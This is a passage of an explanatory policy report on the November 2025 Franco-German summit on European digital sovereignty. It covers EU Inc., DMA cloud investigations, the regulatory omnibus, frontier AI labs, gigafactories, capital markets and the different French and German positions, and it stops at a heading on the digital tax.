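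Each of the 27 member states has its own company law. A founder in Lyon who opens a subsidiary in Munich needs German articles of association and a German notary. An investor in Amsterdam who wants to buy shares in the founder's company may first have to pay for advice on French law. The 28th regime would add a set of rules, valid throughout the EU, that a company could choose instead of a national form. The Commission calls this type of company "EU Inc.", and von der Leyen promised in January 2026 that founders would be able to register one online within 48 hours.

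Since 2004 the EU has offered a similar legal form, the *Societas Europaea*, or European company, but it requires €120,000 in capital and leaves many questions to national law. Large groups such as Airbus and SAP use it, but start-ups rarely do. EU Inc. could also disappoint if national courts interpret it differently, and its users would still face 27 sets of tax and employment rules.

In January 2026 Chimits and colleagues described persistent resistance to the project. Trade unions, for example, worry that companies could use a new legal form to avoid giving employees the board seats that German law requires at larger firms. The project was not yet law in July, when France and Germany called its adoption by the end of 2026 "key".

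This reform fits Macron's argument better than anything else on the list. A French company that expands abroad has to deal with differences between national laws while it is still small. An American competitor has usually grown large in a single home market before it enters Europe. Removing the differences would therefore help European start-ups more than Google, without taking rights away from customers.

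### Amazon, Microsoft and the DMA

The two governments were more specific about competition. According to heise online, in a joint paper on changes to EU law they asked for the DMA to apply to the cloud, criticised the "predatory practices" of some companies in the cloud and AI markets, and called on the Commission to examine AI as well.

The DMA already listed cloud computing among the services it could cover, but the Commission had never designated a cloud service, because of the way the law counts users. The law presumes that a service is a gatekeeper if its owner is big enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. This works for a search engine, but cloud companies sell mainly to other companies, and a bank with 20 million account holders may count as one customer. So Amazon Web Services (AWS) could lead the European market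 and still miss the threshold.

However, the Commission can designate a service below the threshold after a market investigation. On the day of the summit, it opened separate investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure. A third would examine whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, since lawmakers wrote most of them with consumer platforms in mind. Akkoc (2025) noted in *EU moves to delay ‘high-risk’ AI rules, cut cookie banners* that the Commission left out Google Cloud, even though it is the third-largest provider.

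Evidence supported the complaint about unfair practices. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that cloud customers rarely switch, partly because providers charge them for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage. A company that runs Microsoft's server software on AWS, for instance, can pay more for it than it would on Azure. Companies that use this software may therefore stay with Microsoft even if a European cloud is cheaper and better.

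Euronews' *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026, seven months after opening the investigations, the Commission moved to put Azure and AWS under strict rules to stimulate competition, and that this could annoy Washington. A gatekeeper has six months after its designation to comply, so even if the designation had been final that day, neither company would have had to change anything before 25 December 2026.

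The request is harder to fulfil for AI because the DMA has categories for search engines and virtual assistants but none for AI models or chatbots. The Commission could try to fit a chatbot into an existing category or ask Parliament and the Council to add a new one. Adding a category would mean new regulation of a young technology, which is hard to reconcile with Macron's slogan.

Blankertz, who works for an anti-monopoly organisation, called the cloud investigations a sensible first step but doubted that even an updated DMA could reverse market concentration. The DMA is a fairly rigid list of duties, whereas the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position can cover new kinds of conduct. She suggested that breaking up the companies might also need to be considered. The EU's Data Act already obliges cloud providers to help customers switch and will ban switching charges from January 2027,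 so the DMA would have to do more than that.

Stricter rules for Amazon and Microsoft might also help Google, which complained to the Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing in 2024 and withdrew the complaint ten days after the investigations began. If customers become free to leave Azure, many may go to Google Cloud. That would be good for competition, but it would not make Europe less dependent on the United States, which is why the French government also wants a European preference.

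### The DSA under American pressure

France did not apply "innovate before regulating" to social media. Macron wanted a new ban for children under 15, and Lescure stressed enforcement of the DSA and DMA in his opening speech, while Wildberger talked more about rules being too complicated, according to heise online.

Enforcing the two laws soon risked American retaliation. In November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in both laws. In early December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, the first fine under that law. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on all American platforms and the American people. Chimits and colleagues report that on 16 December the Trump administration named European companies it might retaliate against, including SAP,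 Mistral, Capgemini, Siemens and Spotify.

A week later the US government barred Thierry Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country. Breton, a former French minister, had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner. Macron condemned the bans as intimidation and coercion aimed at Europe's digital sovereignty. In Toulon in August, he had already promised a response to American sanctions over digital rules.

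Mistral's presence on the American list shows how the two French demands can conflict. Macron wanted lighter rules so that companies like Mistral could grow, and firm rules for American platforms. If the US government responds to the firm rules by punishing Mistral, the company will suffer for a law that has little to do with its business. France's position is still defensible, since giving in to one threat invites another, but it exposes some of the companies France wants to promote to retaliation.

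The simplification agenda also carries a less obvious risk, because a cut to the DSA or DMA that Brussels presents as simplification could look very much like a concession to the United States. On 19 November the Commission also launched a "digital fitness check", a review of how well its digital laws work together, and Armangau and Genovese reported that it would include both laws. Virkkunen announced that more simplification would follow. In July 2026 France and Germany said they expected the review to bring "a meaningful reduction of administrative burdens", particularly for smaller companies. American officials want the same two laws weakened for different reasons.

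The Commission has denied that it intends to give way. In a July 2026 reply to Parliament, it welcomed the call for the EU to remain sovereign in enforcing its digital laws, including the DSA (European Commission, 2026).

### Simplification or deregulation?

Opposition to the omnibus began before the summit. After a draft leaked on 6 November, 127 civil society organisations and three political groups in the European Parliament criticised it, according to Geese. Three NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the changes "go far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of the GDPR and the AI Act. Members of Parliament told Armangau and Genovese anonymously that they feared American technology companies would benefit most. They accused these companies of delaying compliance and spending record sums on lobbying.

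Critics had little chance to say this in Berlin. The panel on the omnibus consisted of Wildberger, Le Hénanff, Virkkunen and Oliver Grün, who heads associations of small and medium-sized technology firms. All four came from governments or institutions that wanted the package, or from an industry that stood to benefit. Blankertz reported that civil society got only two short contributions at the end of a different panel, with no room for debate. She also pointed out that Bitkom, which held the largest side event, has big American companies as members.

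More fundamentally, she asked whether European companies would behave differently from American ones if they had the same freedom and the same kind of investors. A French equivalent of Facebook would have the same reasons to profile its users. Macron didn't answer her question in the reported passages.

*European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Hassel and Kitsch, 2025) criticizes the summit for treating sovereignty as a matter of how much infrastructure Europe can build and neglecting who controls it. Regulation is one of the few means of control that Europe already has. *Can Europe Build Digital Sovereignty While Safeguarding Its Rights Legacy?* (Manger and Mishra, 2025) describes Europe as moving beyond its ten-year role as the world's benchmark for digital rules. If so, Europe is giving up a strength before it has the industry meant to replace it.

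The governments replied that they wanted to remove only what was unnecessary. According to the German Chancellery, Merz spoke of "unnecessary regulation" at the summit, and the July 2026 declaration promised simplification "while maintaining relevant standards and policy goals". Some of their examples fit this description. Heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* mentions a German request to use consistent terms across laws, because the AI Act and the EU's rules on machinery defined the same expressions differently. Unlike that change, the new definition of personal data could affect people's rights, so calling both of them simplification makes the package harder to judge.

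Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, criticised the changes from the other side, arguing that they were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). She has a point about the AI half of the package. The obligations for the eight categories of high-risk use have not changed, so companies that found them too heavy in 2025 will face the same obligations in December 2027.

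### Did regulation hold European companies back?

The timing of Europe's decline doesn't fit Macron's explanation very well. Synergy Research Group estimates that European providers' share of their home cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022 and has been stable since. The DMA began to apply in 2023 and the first parts of the AI Act in 2025. The high-risk rules that France wanted to delay had not yet applied, so they could have done harm only by making companies and investors nervous in advance.

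Comparisons with other rich countries support the same conclusion. Japan and Canada have much lighter AI rules than the EU, and neither has produced a rival to Amazon's cloud. Britain has no AI Act, and Google bought its best-known AI company, DeepMind, in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied. These countries lack the United States' large supply of venture capital and its home market of over 300 million people with one main language.

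The GDPR is the law with the best evidence against it. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. Some of those apps were probably worthless or abused people's data, but probably not all of them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR began to apply, and that Google lost less business than its smaller competitors.

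These results support the narrower version of Macron's claim, that uniform rules burden small companies more than large ones. They don't show that European companies were harmed more than American ones of the same size, since the GDPR applied to every app with European users.

Companies give different answers about regulation depending on who asks. Geese wrote that European digital firms complain to her mainly about a lack of investment and long-term planning security, not data protection. In the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, more than half of the small and medium-sized companies surveyed named regulation and red tape as their greatest challenge. Both can be true, because the survey covered bakeries and builders as well as software companies, and "regulation" included everything from tax forms to building permits.

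The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries are equivalent to tariffs of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. These estimates are rough, partly because they can include the effects of differences in language and taste as well as legal barriers. Still, they suggest that Macron was closer to the real problem at the Grand Palais, when he talked about Europe's tariffs on itself, than in Berlin. A start-up that wants to sell in 27 countries would gain more from a working single market than from 16 extra months to comply with the AI Act, an extension its American competitors also get.

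## How did France propose to build European AI companies?

"We clearly want to design our own solutions," Macron said in Berlin, according to Daily Sabah (2025). To do this in AI, a company needs researchers to develop a model, computing power to train it, investors to fund both until revenue arrives, and customers. If any of these is missing, the others don't help much. A strong research team in Paris that can't get enough chips may move to California, and one that has chips but no customers will run out of money.

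The French side proposed several measures in Berlin, mostly without detail. Lescure asked for funding, measures to keep European capital in Europe and public contracts reserved for European companies, according to Numeum's *Europe does not want to be the technological “vassal”* (2025). Numeum's summary of the agenda adds training and attracting talent, building computing capacity and speeding up the use of AI in businesses. The aim was for the next generation of AI to come from Europe.

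### Researchers and a frontier lab

Europe has less trouble training AI researchers than employing them. The three founders of Mistral, France's best-known AI company, are French, but they gained much of their experience at American companies, Google DeepMind and Meta. Pay is part of the problem. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million each. In May of that year, Macron promised a total of €100 million to attract foreign scientists in all fields to France.

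The main research proposal in Berlin was a joint effort on frontier AI. France and Germany wanted a "world-leading environment for public-private development of frontier AI in Europe" (quoted in Blankertz). The Commission had already introduced a Frontier AI Initiative as part of its Apply AI Strategy, according to OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026). It published that strategy in October 2025, a month before the summit.

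By January 2026 the plan was for a leading European lab with public and private money, and 30 top researchers supported it, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported from an internal document. France, Germany and the Commission were to launch the initiative in late March. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* described a non-profit lab with four early priorities:

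- reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself
- physical AI, for machines such as robots
- world models, which predict how a physical scene will change

The lab took longer than planned. In April the European Commission held the first meeting of an expert forum for developers, investors and industry, which it announced in *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. According to the German government, in July France and Germany were still "structuring" the entities that would carry out the initiative and expected a third country to join by the end of the summer.

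The initiative launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 under a slightly different name, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). More countries had joined than the two governments had expected in July. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as founders, together with the Commission. The governments contribute time on public computers. Private partners contribute money, and have committed €800 million over five years according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects the lab to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

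The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough to employ a few hundred well-paid researchers but not to compete with Meta on salaries. The lab may also get 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most AI models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives that figure, but AI agents wrote and published the article without a human reading it first, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, the lab would have the equivalent of about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. That is plenty for testing new ideas, but the leading American companies train their models on far larger clusters.

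The founders seem to have designed the lab with this in mind. Le Fil IA describes the lab's purpose as studying new kinds of AI architecture, such as world models, and a small lab has a better chance of finding a new method than of outspending OpenAI on the current one. But the lab is also supposed to do open research, so if it publishes a breakthrough, American companies can apply the method with many times the computing power. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, instead wanted to use the Frontier AI Initiative for security-sensitive research that is best done in-house under careful oversight, which would be difficult for an open lab.

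Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is also running a €125 million competition, Next Frontier AI, to create new AI labs in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND aims to create three labs, which would each get about €42 million if the money were split equally. That is seed money, so the labs would need private investors almost immediately. France plans a similar agency, and in July the two governments agreed that the two agencies would set joint challenges for inventors.

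### Computing power and the gigafactories

Researchers in Europe can already apply for time on the EU's shared supercomputers, but the shares are small. In February 2026 the EuroHPC JU, which runs them, offered the winner of a "Frontier AI Grand Challenge" up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

The larger plan is for AI "gigafactories", the Commission's name for computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them, at a total cost of €30 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). The news agency Xinhua reported that von der Leyen confirmed the plan in Dublin on 13 November, when EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. She said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, so the gigafactories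 would cover at most 6% of that amount.

The source of the €30 billion is less clear. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU planned to invest €10 billion, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* put the public support on offer at just under €10 billion. Stan wrote that only about €1 billion was committed. These figures can all be right if companies are to pay about two thirds of the total and governments have so far budgeted only a small part of their third.

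The average gigafactory would cost about €4.3 billion. The German company Schwarz Digits plans to spend more than twice as much on a single data centre with 100,000 GPUs, so either some gigafactories will be smaller than the Commission described or the bidders will have to add a lot of their own money. Schwarz Digits and Deutsche Telekom are among the bidders. As with other subsidies, the public could end up paying for something a company would have built anyway.

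Building a computing centre also doesn't create an AI company. If Mistral can't fill a gigafactory near Paris, the operator will look for other tenants, and the ones with the most money are American. The EU could reserve capacity for European developers, but it would then have to pay for machines left idle when those developers don't need them.

### Who pledged the €12 billion?

AFP and the German Chancellery reported the companies' pledges in Berlin without a breakdown, but company announcements from the same two days account for nearly all of the €12 billion.

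| Who | For what | Amount | Period | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Digits | Data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin | €11 billion | Construction until the end of 2027 | 17 November, the day before the summit |
| Companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative | AI projects and partnerships | About €1 billion in total | Not stated | At the summit |
| Nextcloud | AI functions for its office software, more developers | €250 million, possibly part of the €1 billion | Five years | At the summit |

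Schwarz Digits belongs to the group that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. According to Schwarz Digits' *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025), the data centre will stand on the site of a former power plant and initially draw up to 200 megawatts, a little over 1% of Europe's data-centre capacity in 2024. *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center*, from Germany's trade and investment agency GTAI, calls the data centre the largest single investment in the group's history and links the ceremony to the summit.

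If the €12 billion includes this data centre, as seems very likely from the arithmetic, one German retailer had announced about 90% of the total before Macron arrived in Berlin. The investment is real and useful, but the retailer had chosen a site and arranged a ground-breaking ceremony before the speech, so it is poor evidence that the summit raised money.

The remaining billion is harder to account for. *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025), an article in the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, lists the main announcements, many of which were ordinary contracts or cooperation agreements. Mercedes said it was using image software from Black Forest Labs, a start-up in Freiburg. The insurer Allianz would use Parloa's AI agents to answer customers. Helsing and Mistral extended an existing partnership to develop military AI, for example to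 recognise targets. SAP and Bleu promised to help each other in a crisis but had not yet worked out how.

Nextcloud's €250 million pledge comes to €50 million a year. The company already spent "tens of millions of euros" a year on research and development, so part of the pledge may be money it would have spent anyway.

For comparison, Amazon forecast in February 2026 that it would spend about $200 billion on long-term investments that year, and Google's parent company Alphabet forecast at least $175 billion. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but most of it is for data centres and chips. At that rate, Amazon would spend the Berlin total in less than four weeks.

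### European savings

Numeum reported that Macron told the summit Europe could attract more capital if the legal framework was clear. Several ministers added that Europeans' large savings should reach European companies, but Blankertz heard no specifics about how.

Former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta estimated in a 2024 report for the EU that about €300 billion of European households' savings flows abroad each year, mostly to the United States. For example, a retired dentist in Lille may keep half her money in a savings account and the rest in a global share fund that invests mostly in American companies. A little of her savings then helps to pay for Microsoft's data centres, while almost none reaches local start-ups.

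Start-ups notice this most when they need hundreds of millions of euros, because few European funds are large enough to provide that much. They turn to American investors, who may want the company to move its headquarters or sell itself to an American buyer. Mistral also took American money in its early rounds. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch chip-machine maker. That was a success for European capital, but most of the money came from one unusually rich manufacturer, so the round is little evidence of how well Europe's capital markets work.

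The July 2026 declaration has the details that were missing in Berlin. France and Germany want a "Savings and Investment Union", the EU's current name for a single capital market. A package of laws would give new tasks to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, so that a fund or stock exchange could operate across borders while dealing with fewer national supervisors. The two governments wanted a common position among the member states by October and a final agreement by the end of the year. They also launched a Franco-German network, open to other countries, for financing companies that have outgrown their first investors.

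Another measure is the "Finance Europe" label for savings products that invest at least 70% of their money in Europe. It would help savers who want to keep their money on the continent, but a fund could earn the label by buying shares in L'Oréal and Siemens, which already have all the capital they need. Getting savings into young AI companies requires pension funds and insurers to accept more risk, and national tax, pension and insolvency laws affect that more than a label does. The EU has been trying to unite its capital markets since 2015, with modest results.

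The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy stakes in companies working on AI, semiconductors and satellite communications. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum looks like all promise*, Gupta (2026) doubts that the fund will reach its planned €50 billion. He argues that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it depends on private investors, as this fund would.

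The record of the EU AI Champions Initiative gives some support to a more hopeful view. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a partner at the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, set up the industry group in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. By the Berlin summit, the initiative counted about €20 billion as mobilised, according to Kerkmann and Bomke. That is 13% of the money in 15% of the time, so it was nearly on schedule by its own count. But the initiative decides what to count, and investors might have made many of the same deals without it.

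### Mistral and SAP in the civil service

Macron's government is also a customer, so it could influence demand more directly. On the day of the summit, France and Germany announced that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP to bring AI into public administration. BMDS's joint press release, *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), describes four parts of the planned partnership.

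The first is an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system with built-in AI. Large organisations use ERP software to manage their accounts, purchasing and staff. The second is automation of financial work, such as sorting invoices and checking them for an audit. If a prefecture receives the same bill twice, for example, the software should flag it before anyone pays it again. The third is AI agents that would draft texts and budget justifications for civil servants and help citizens fill in forms or find out whether they qualify for a benefit. The fourth is training, with joint labs where officials would learn to work with the systems.

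A board chaired by French and German ministers is to steer the project within a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint digital projects by EU member states. An EDIC needs at least three member states, so the two countries would have to bring in another or use an existing consortium.

The two governments and two companies planned to follow the announcement with a binding framework agreement, to be signed by mid-2026, which would settle the scope, management and financing. Administrations would then introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030. Blankertz wrote that both governments had pledged to adopt the partnership's products over those of American technology companies, but in the press release they stated only an intention.

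It is unclear whether the four parties ever signed the framework agreement. The July 2026 declaration came out just after the deadline, but its passages on AI and on modernising government do not mention the partnership. There is also no clear evidence that the partnership had produced a working system by December 2026. The French government rolled out an AI assistant for its civil servants in 2026, as Lellouche reported in June, but that appears to be a separate project.

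Even if the partnership succeeds, it may not do much for new companies. SAP is one of the world's largest software makers, and many public bodies use its ERP systems. Adding AI to those systems would make them harder to leave. The partners say other European suppliers may join, but the announcement leaves open the technical details that will determine whether a 20-person start-up could sell a better invoice checker through the same system.

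The advantages for Mistral are clearer. Government work would bring steady revenue and many French and German documents for testing its models. It would also bring legal obligations, because the AI Act treats some systems that help authorities decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. The delay to those rules may therefore give the partnership more time as well.

### Selling AI to industry

Private customers matter more in the long run, because the state buys only a small part of any economy's software. On 20 April 2026 a group of French and German executives gave both governments a report on AI in seven key sectors, according to Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue* (2026). In July the governments made industrial AI "a key priority", especially for smaller firms, and promised to pick model projects in strategic industries such as carmaking.

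They also supported a larger subsidy scheme. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries launched a joint project for industrial AI in September 2026, with more than €10 billion to follow. The project is an "important project of common European interest", a category that lets governments give companies subsidies that EU competition rules normally forbid.

Macron returned to the subject with Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, where EFAI also began. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised to work together on AI. For example, BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles, Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on a lower-emission aircraft, and Mistral and ASML will build computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete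 in AI race*. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion.

Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that the eight companies' projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. This figure is the French presidency's estimate of extra European GDP in the early 2030s and is separate from the €150 billion that investors earmarked in 2025.

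### Could this close the gap?

"We can win this race and we want to win this race," Macron said at the end of the Paris summit. Europe was a long way behind at the time. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the American ones. DW noted that Mistral always seems to come up when people discuss future European champions, which suggests that there are few other candidates.

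European companies do better in narrower markets. Kerkmann and Bomke reported that Black Forest Labs sells its image models to Adobe, Samsung and even Meta. Zu Fürstenberg told them that industrial companies choose European AI start-ups because they are "among the best in the world", not because they are European. She invests in such start-ups, but the Black Forest Labs example supports her claim because Meta has no reason to favour European suppliers.

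The obvious objection to the French plan is that the sums are too small.

| Scheme | Planned size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI lab | Over €1 billion | Launched, with work due to start in spring 2027 |
| Next Frontier AI (Germany) | €125 million | Competition launched |
| Joint industrial AI project | Over €10 billion | Launched by 19 countries in September |
| AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | Bidding opened in July |
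| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | In preparation |

These amounts cover different periods, include private money that nobody has yet promised, and are not all for AI. But even if Europe raised every euro and spent it in a single year, the total of about €91 billion would be roughly half what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. If the aim is to train a general model as good as the best American one, and to repeat this every few months, the objection is right.

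The usual reply is that Europe doesn't need to do this. A turbine manufacturer can download an open model, train it further on 20 years of its own maintenance records and run it on a few dozen GPUs in its own building. The original developer has already paid for the most expensive part. The manufacturer's advantage is its records, which OpenAI doesn't have. No foreign government can switch off the copy of the model on the manufacturer's servers. BMW's crash tests and Airbus's flight data could be valuable in the same way.

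Blankertz makes the related argument that treating frontier AI as a race copies an American strategy, and that trying to catch up will strengthen the large American companies because they have so much influence over the research agenda. She points out that China has pursued more open models that spread widely. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the Americans despite limits on the chips they can buy, which suggests that success doesn't depend only on money and chips. But the Chinese developers still have far more of both than EFAI will have.

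This reply works well for turbines but has limits. A better general model often beats an older specialised one, even at the specialist's own task, so the manufacturer may have to start again with each new generation. The best open models are Chinese, and the companies behind them could stop releasing new versions. In some fields, second best isn't good enough. A bank whose software finds fewer security flaws than its attackers' software will lose money, however good its model is at mortgage work.

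The industrial strategy could produce profitable European AI companies and a reasonable fallback if Washington cuts off access again. Both would be worth having, and pursuing them is a better use of a few billion euros than imitating OpenAI. But that would not amount to winning the AI race, and Macron promised more in Paris than the plans could deliver.

The plans would also do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American chips. Stan pointed out that the gigafactories would run on them. In Paris, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML agreed to create large design centres for chips that go into cars, aircraft and robots, but not for the processors that train large models. Much of the money for European data centres will therefore go to Nvidia. Blankertz expected the same of the €5.5 billion investment in Germany that Google promised a few days before the Berlin summit. Nvidia also owns a stake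 in Mistral.

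## How far did Germany agree with Macron?

Merz and Macron described the danger in nearly the same way but differed on how much governments should do about it, especially on whether buyers should have to favour European products. In Berlin, Merz promised that the German state would change its own purchases, while Macron wanted favouring European products to be a general principle. Over the following year, Germany moved some way towards the French position but did not adopt a European preference for technology.

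### Merz's keynote

Merz said that "tectonic shifts" in the world's centres of power required swift digital action, Rinke and Murray reported for Reuters. He called the contest between the United States and China a "systemic rivalry". He came close to what Macron meant by "vassal" when he said, according to the Danish news agency Ritzau, that Europe's dependence on American and Chinese IT infrastructure had become a means of "power politics".

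Merz said Europe needed more capabilities of its own in AI, quantum technology, cloud computing and microelectronics. He wanted Europe to lead in innovation, but according to Hallam and Jones, he also said it valued openness and did not want to build virtual walls. He added that nobody could "politically regulate or subsidize digital sovereignty into existence" and that governments would have to develop it with business, science and civil society.

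His main qualification, that Europe should seek sovereignty where it is "possible and achievable", is realistic, because Europe has no replacement for Nvidia's processors and could not truthfully promise sovereignty in every field. But what is achievable depends partly on how much a government will pay, and the reports of the speech do not include a figure.

The line about subsidies needs interpretation, because Germany subsidises a lot of technology. Three weeks earlier, in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland*, Merz (2025) had launched a programme that concentrates German funding on six key technologies, including AI and microelectronics. The previous government had promised the American company Intel almost €10 billion for chip factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the factories in July 2025. Merz probably meant that public money can't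 replace companies that want to build something and customers who want to buy it, and Intel's decision supports that point.

The German Chancellery took the idea further in its account of the summit. It said that, for the federal government, digital sovereignty means removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules for innovation. It also mentioned targeted investment and stronger domestic suppliers. Removing bureaucratic hurdles is an odd definition of sovereignty, since a country could remove them all and still depend on three American cloud companies.

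### The state as anchor customer

An "anchor customer" is like an "anchor tenant", the big supermarket whose lease makes a bank willing to finance the rest of a shopping centre. Suppose a software company in Leipzig has 40 small customers, and a ministry orders its product for 20,000 desks over five years. The company can borrow against the contract, hire developers and show other buyers that its product works on a large scale. The ministry gets software for its money and can leave when the contract ends.

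Merz noted that the state is already the main customer in defence and wanted it to play the same role elsewhere. He also supported joint procurement projects between several countries. He did not think he could dictate to private companies, but told them to consider who holds the "master key to the purchased digital solution", heise online reported.

Procurement law complicates this, because a ministry normally has to put a contract of that size out to tender and so can't promise it to the company in Leipzig. If Microsoft makes the best bid, the state becomes Microsoft's anchor customer. The idea therefore requires either tenders in which sovereignty counts or a legal way to avoid a tender. The first option is a mild version of Macron's preference.

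Accounts differ on how far Merz endorsed European preference. Chimits and colleagues write that he publicly aligned himself with Macron on it, although the final communiqué was cautious. Heise online reported only that he did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public procurement. Heise's account fits better with Wildberger's reported refusal to support such a policy at the same summit. It also implies a clear difference between Merz and Macron, who saw buying European as a matter of loyalty.

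### Sovereign desks in the ministries

Merz's most concrete promise was to give the federal administration sovereign digital workplaces within three years, by about the end of 2028. A digital workplace is the software officials use for email, documents, calendars, video calls and shared files. Merz said the state had to be able to work in a crisis.

Merz said that parts of the Chancellery already used openDesk and called it a good example of cooperation with France. openDesk is a package of open-source programs that includes Nextcloud for files and Collabora for documents. ZenDiS, a company that the federal government set up to reduce the administration's dependence on individual suppliers, puts the package together and maintains it. The French administration has its own package, La Suite numérique, and developers from the two countries have worked together on a shared text editor.

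Ordering from ZenDiS also avoids the tendering problem, because EU law lets public bodies order directly from a company they control. A federal ministry can therefore get openDesk without inviting Microsoft to bid, though ZenDiS must still follow procurement rules when it hires outside firms. This makes openDesk one of the few European alternatives that a government can choose without waiting for the EU to adopt a preference.

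No clear public evidence shows how many federal workstations had switched by December 2026, about a third of the way through the three years. Merz also left open whether Microsoft Office would be replaced, and the word "sovereign" is broad enough for a ministry to choose, for example, Delos, an SAP subsidiary set up to offer Microsoft's software from German data centres. Bleu does much the same in France, and both depend on Microsoft's updates.

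Other German administrations have had mixed results with such a switch. The northern state of Schleswig-Holstein moved about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software by October 2025, though staff complained about disruption. Munich moved most of its city computers to the open-source system Linux over about a decade, but the city council voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Three years is a short time to switch the whole federal administration, which has many specialised programs that work only with Microsoft's products.

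### France and Germany, point by point

| Issue | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | European champions, so that Europe is nobody's "vassal" | Sovereignty where achievable, without self-sufficiency |
| Purchasing | A European preference, starting with public contracts | The state as anchor customer, with no firm position on "Buy European" clauses |
| American firms | No general exclusion, but limits for important functions | Open to anyone who follows the rules |
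| Regulation | Innovation first, with firm enforcement of the DSA and DMA | Simpler rules and less bureaucracy |
| Data protection | Targeted simplification and demanding standards | Data security before data protection |
| Digital tax | A national tax since 2019 | A levy under discussion |

The difference on regulation was already apparent in the morning, when Wildberger and Lescure opened the summit. Wildberger said that having a real choice was the core of digital sovereignty and that Europe had been a customer and spectator for too long. He blamed complicated rules and poor infrastructure, and placed his hopes in AI, which according to heise online he said "can become our comeback, the digital comeback for Europe."

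Lescure did not contradict him, but was more concerned with enforcing the DSA and DMA. He also said that some providers could not be allowed to perform important functions in Europe, for example in financial markets. He made the French case for a European preference and called the single market a superpower that could help build European projects. Both governments wanted to extend the DMA to the cloud, so the two ministers were not arguing over whether the EU should have it.

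Some companies wanted both governments to be tougher. Jan Oetjen, who heads the German router maker Fritz, urged them to act "uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone". Heise online doubted that the two countries could be that tough.

Merz's remark about data was a larger departure from German tradition. He wanted to put data security ahead of data protection and called this a good offer to citizens and companies. Data security means keeping information safe from thieves, spies and accidents. Data protection also limits what the rightful holder may do with it. A hospital with excellent locks and encryption would still break data protection law if it sold its patient list to an advertiser. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, so it was striking that a German chancellor took this position while Le Hénanff asked for demanding standards. In practice,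 both governments supported changes to the GDPR, so they were closer than these remarks suggest.

### The digital tax

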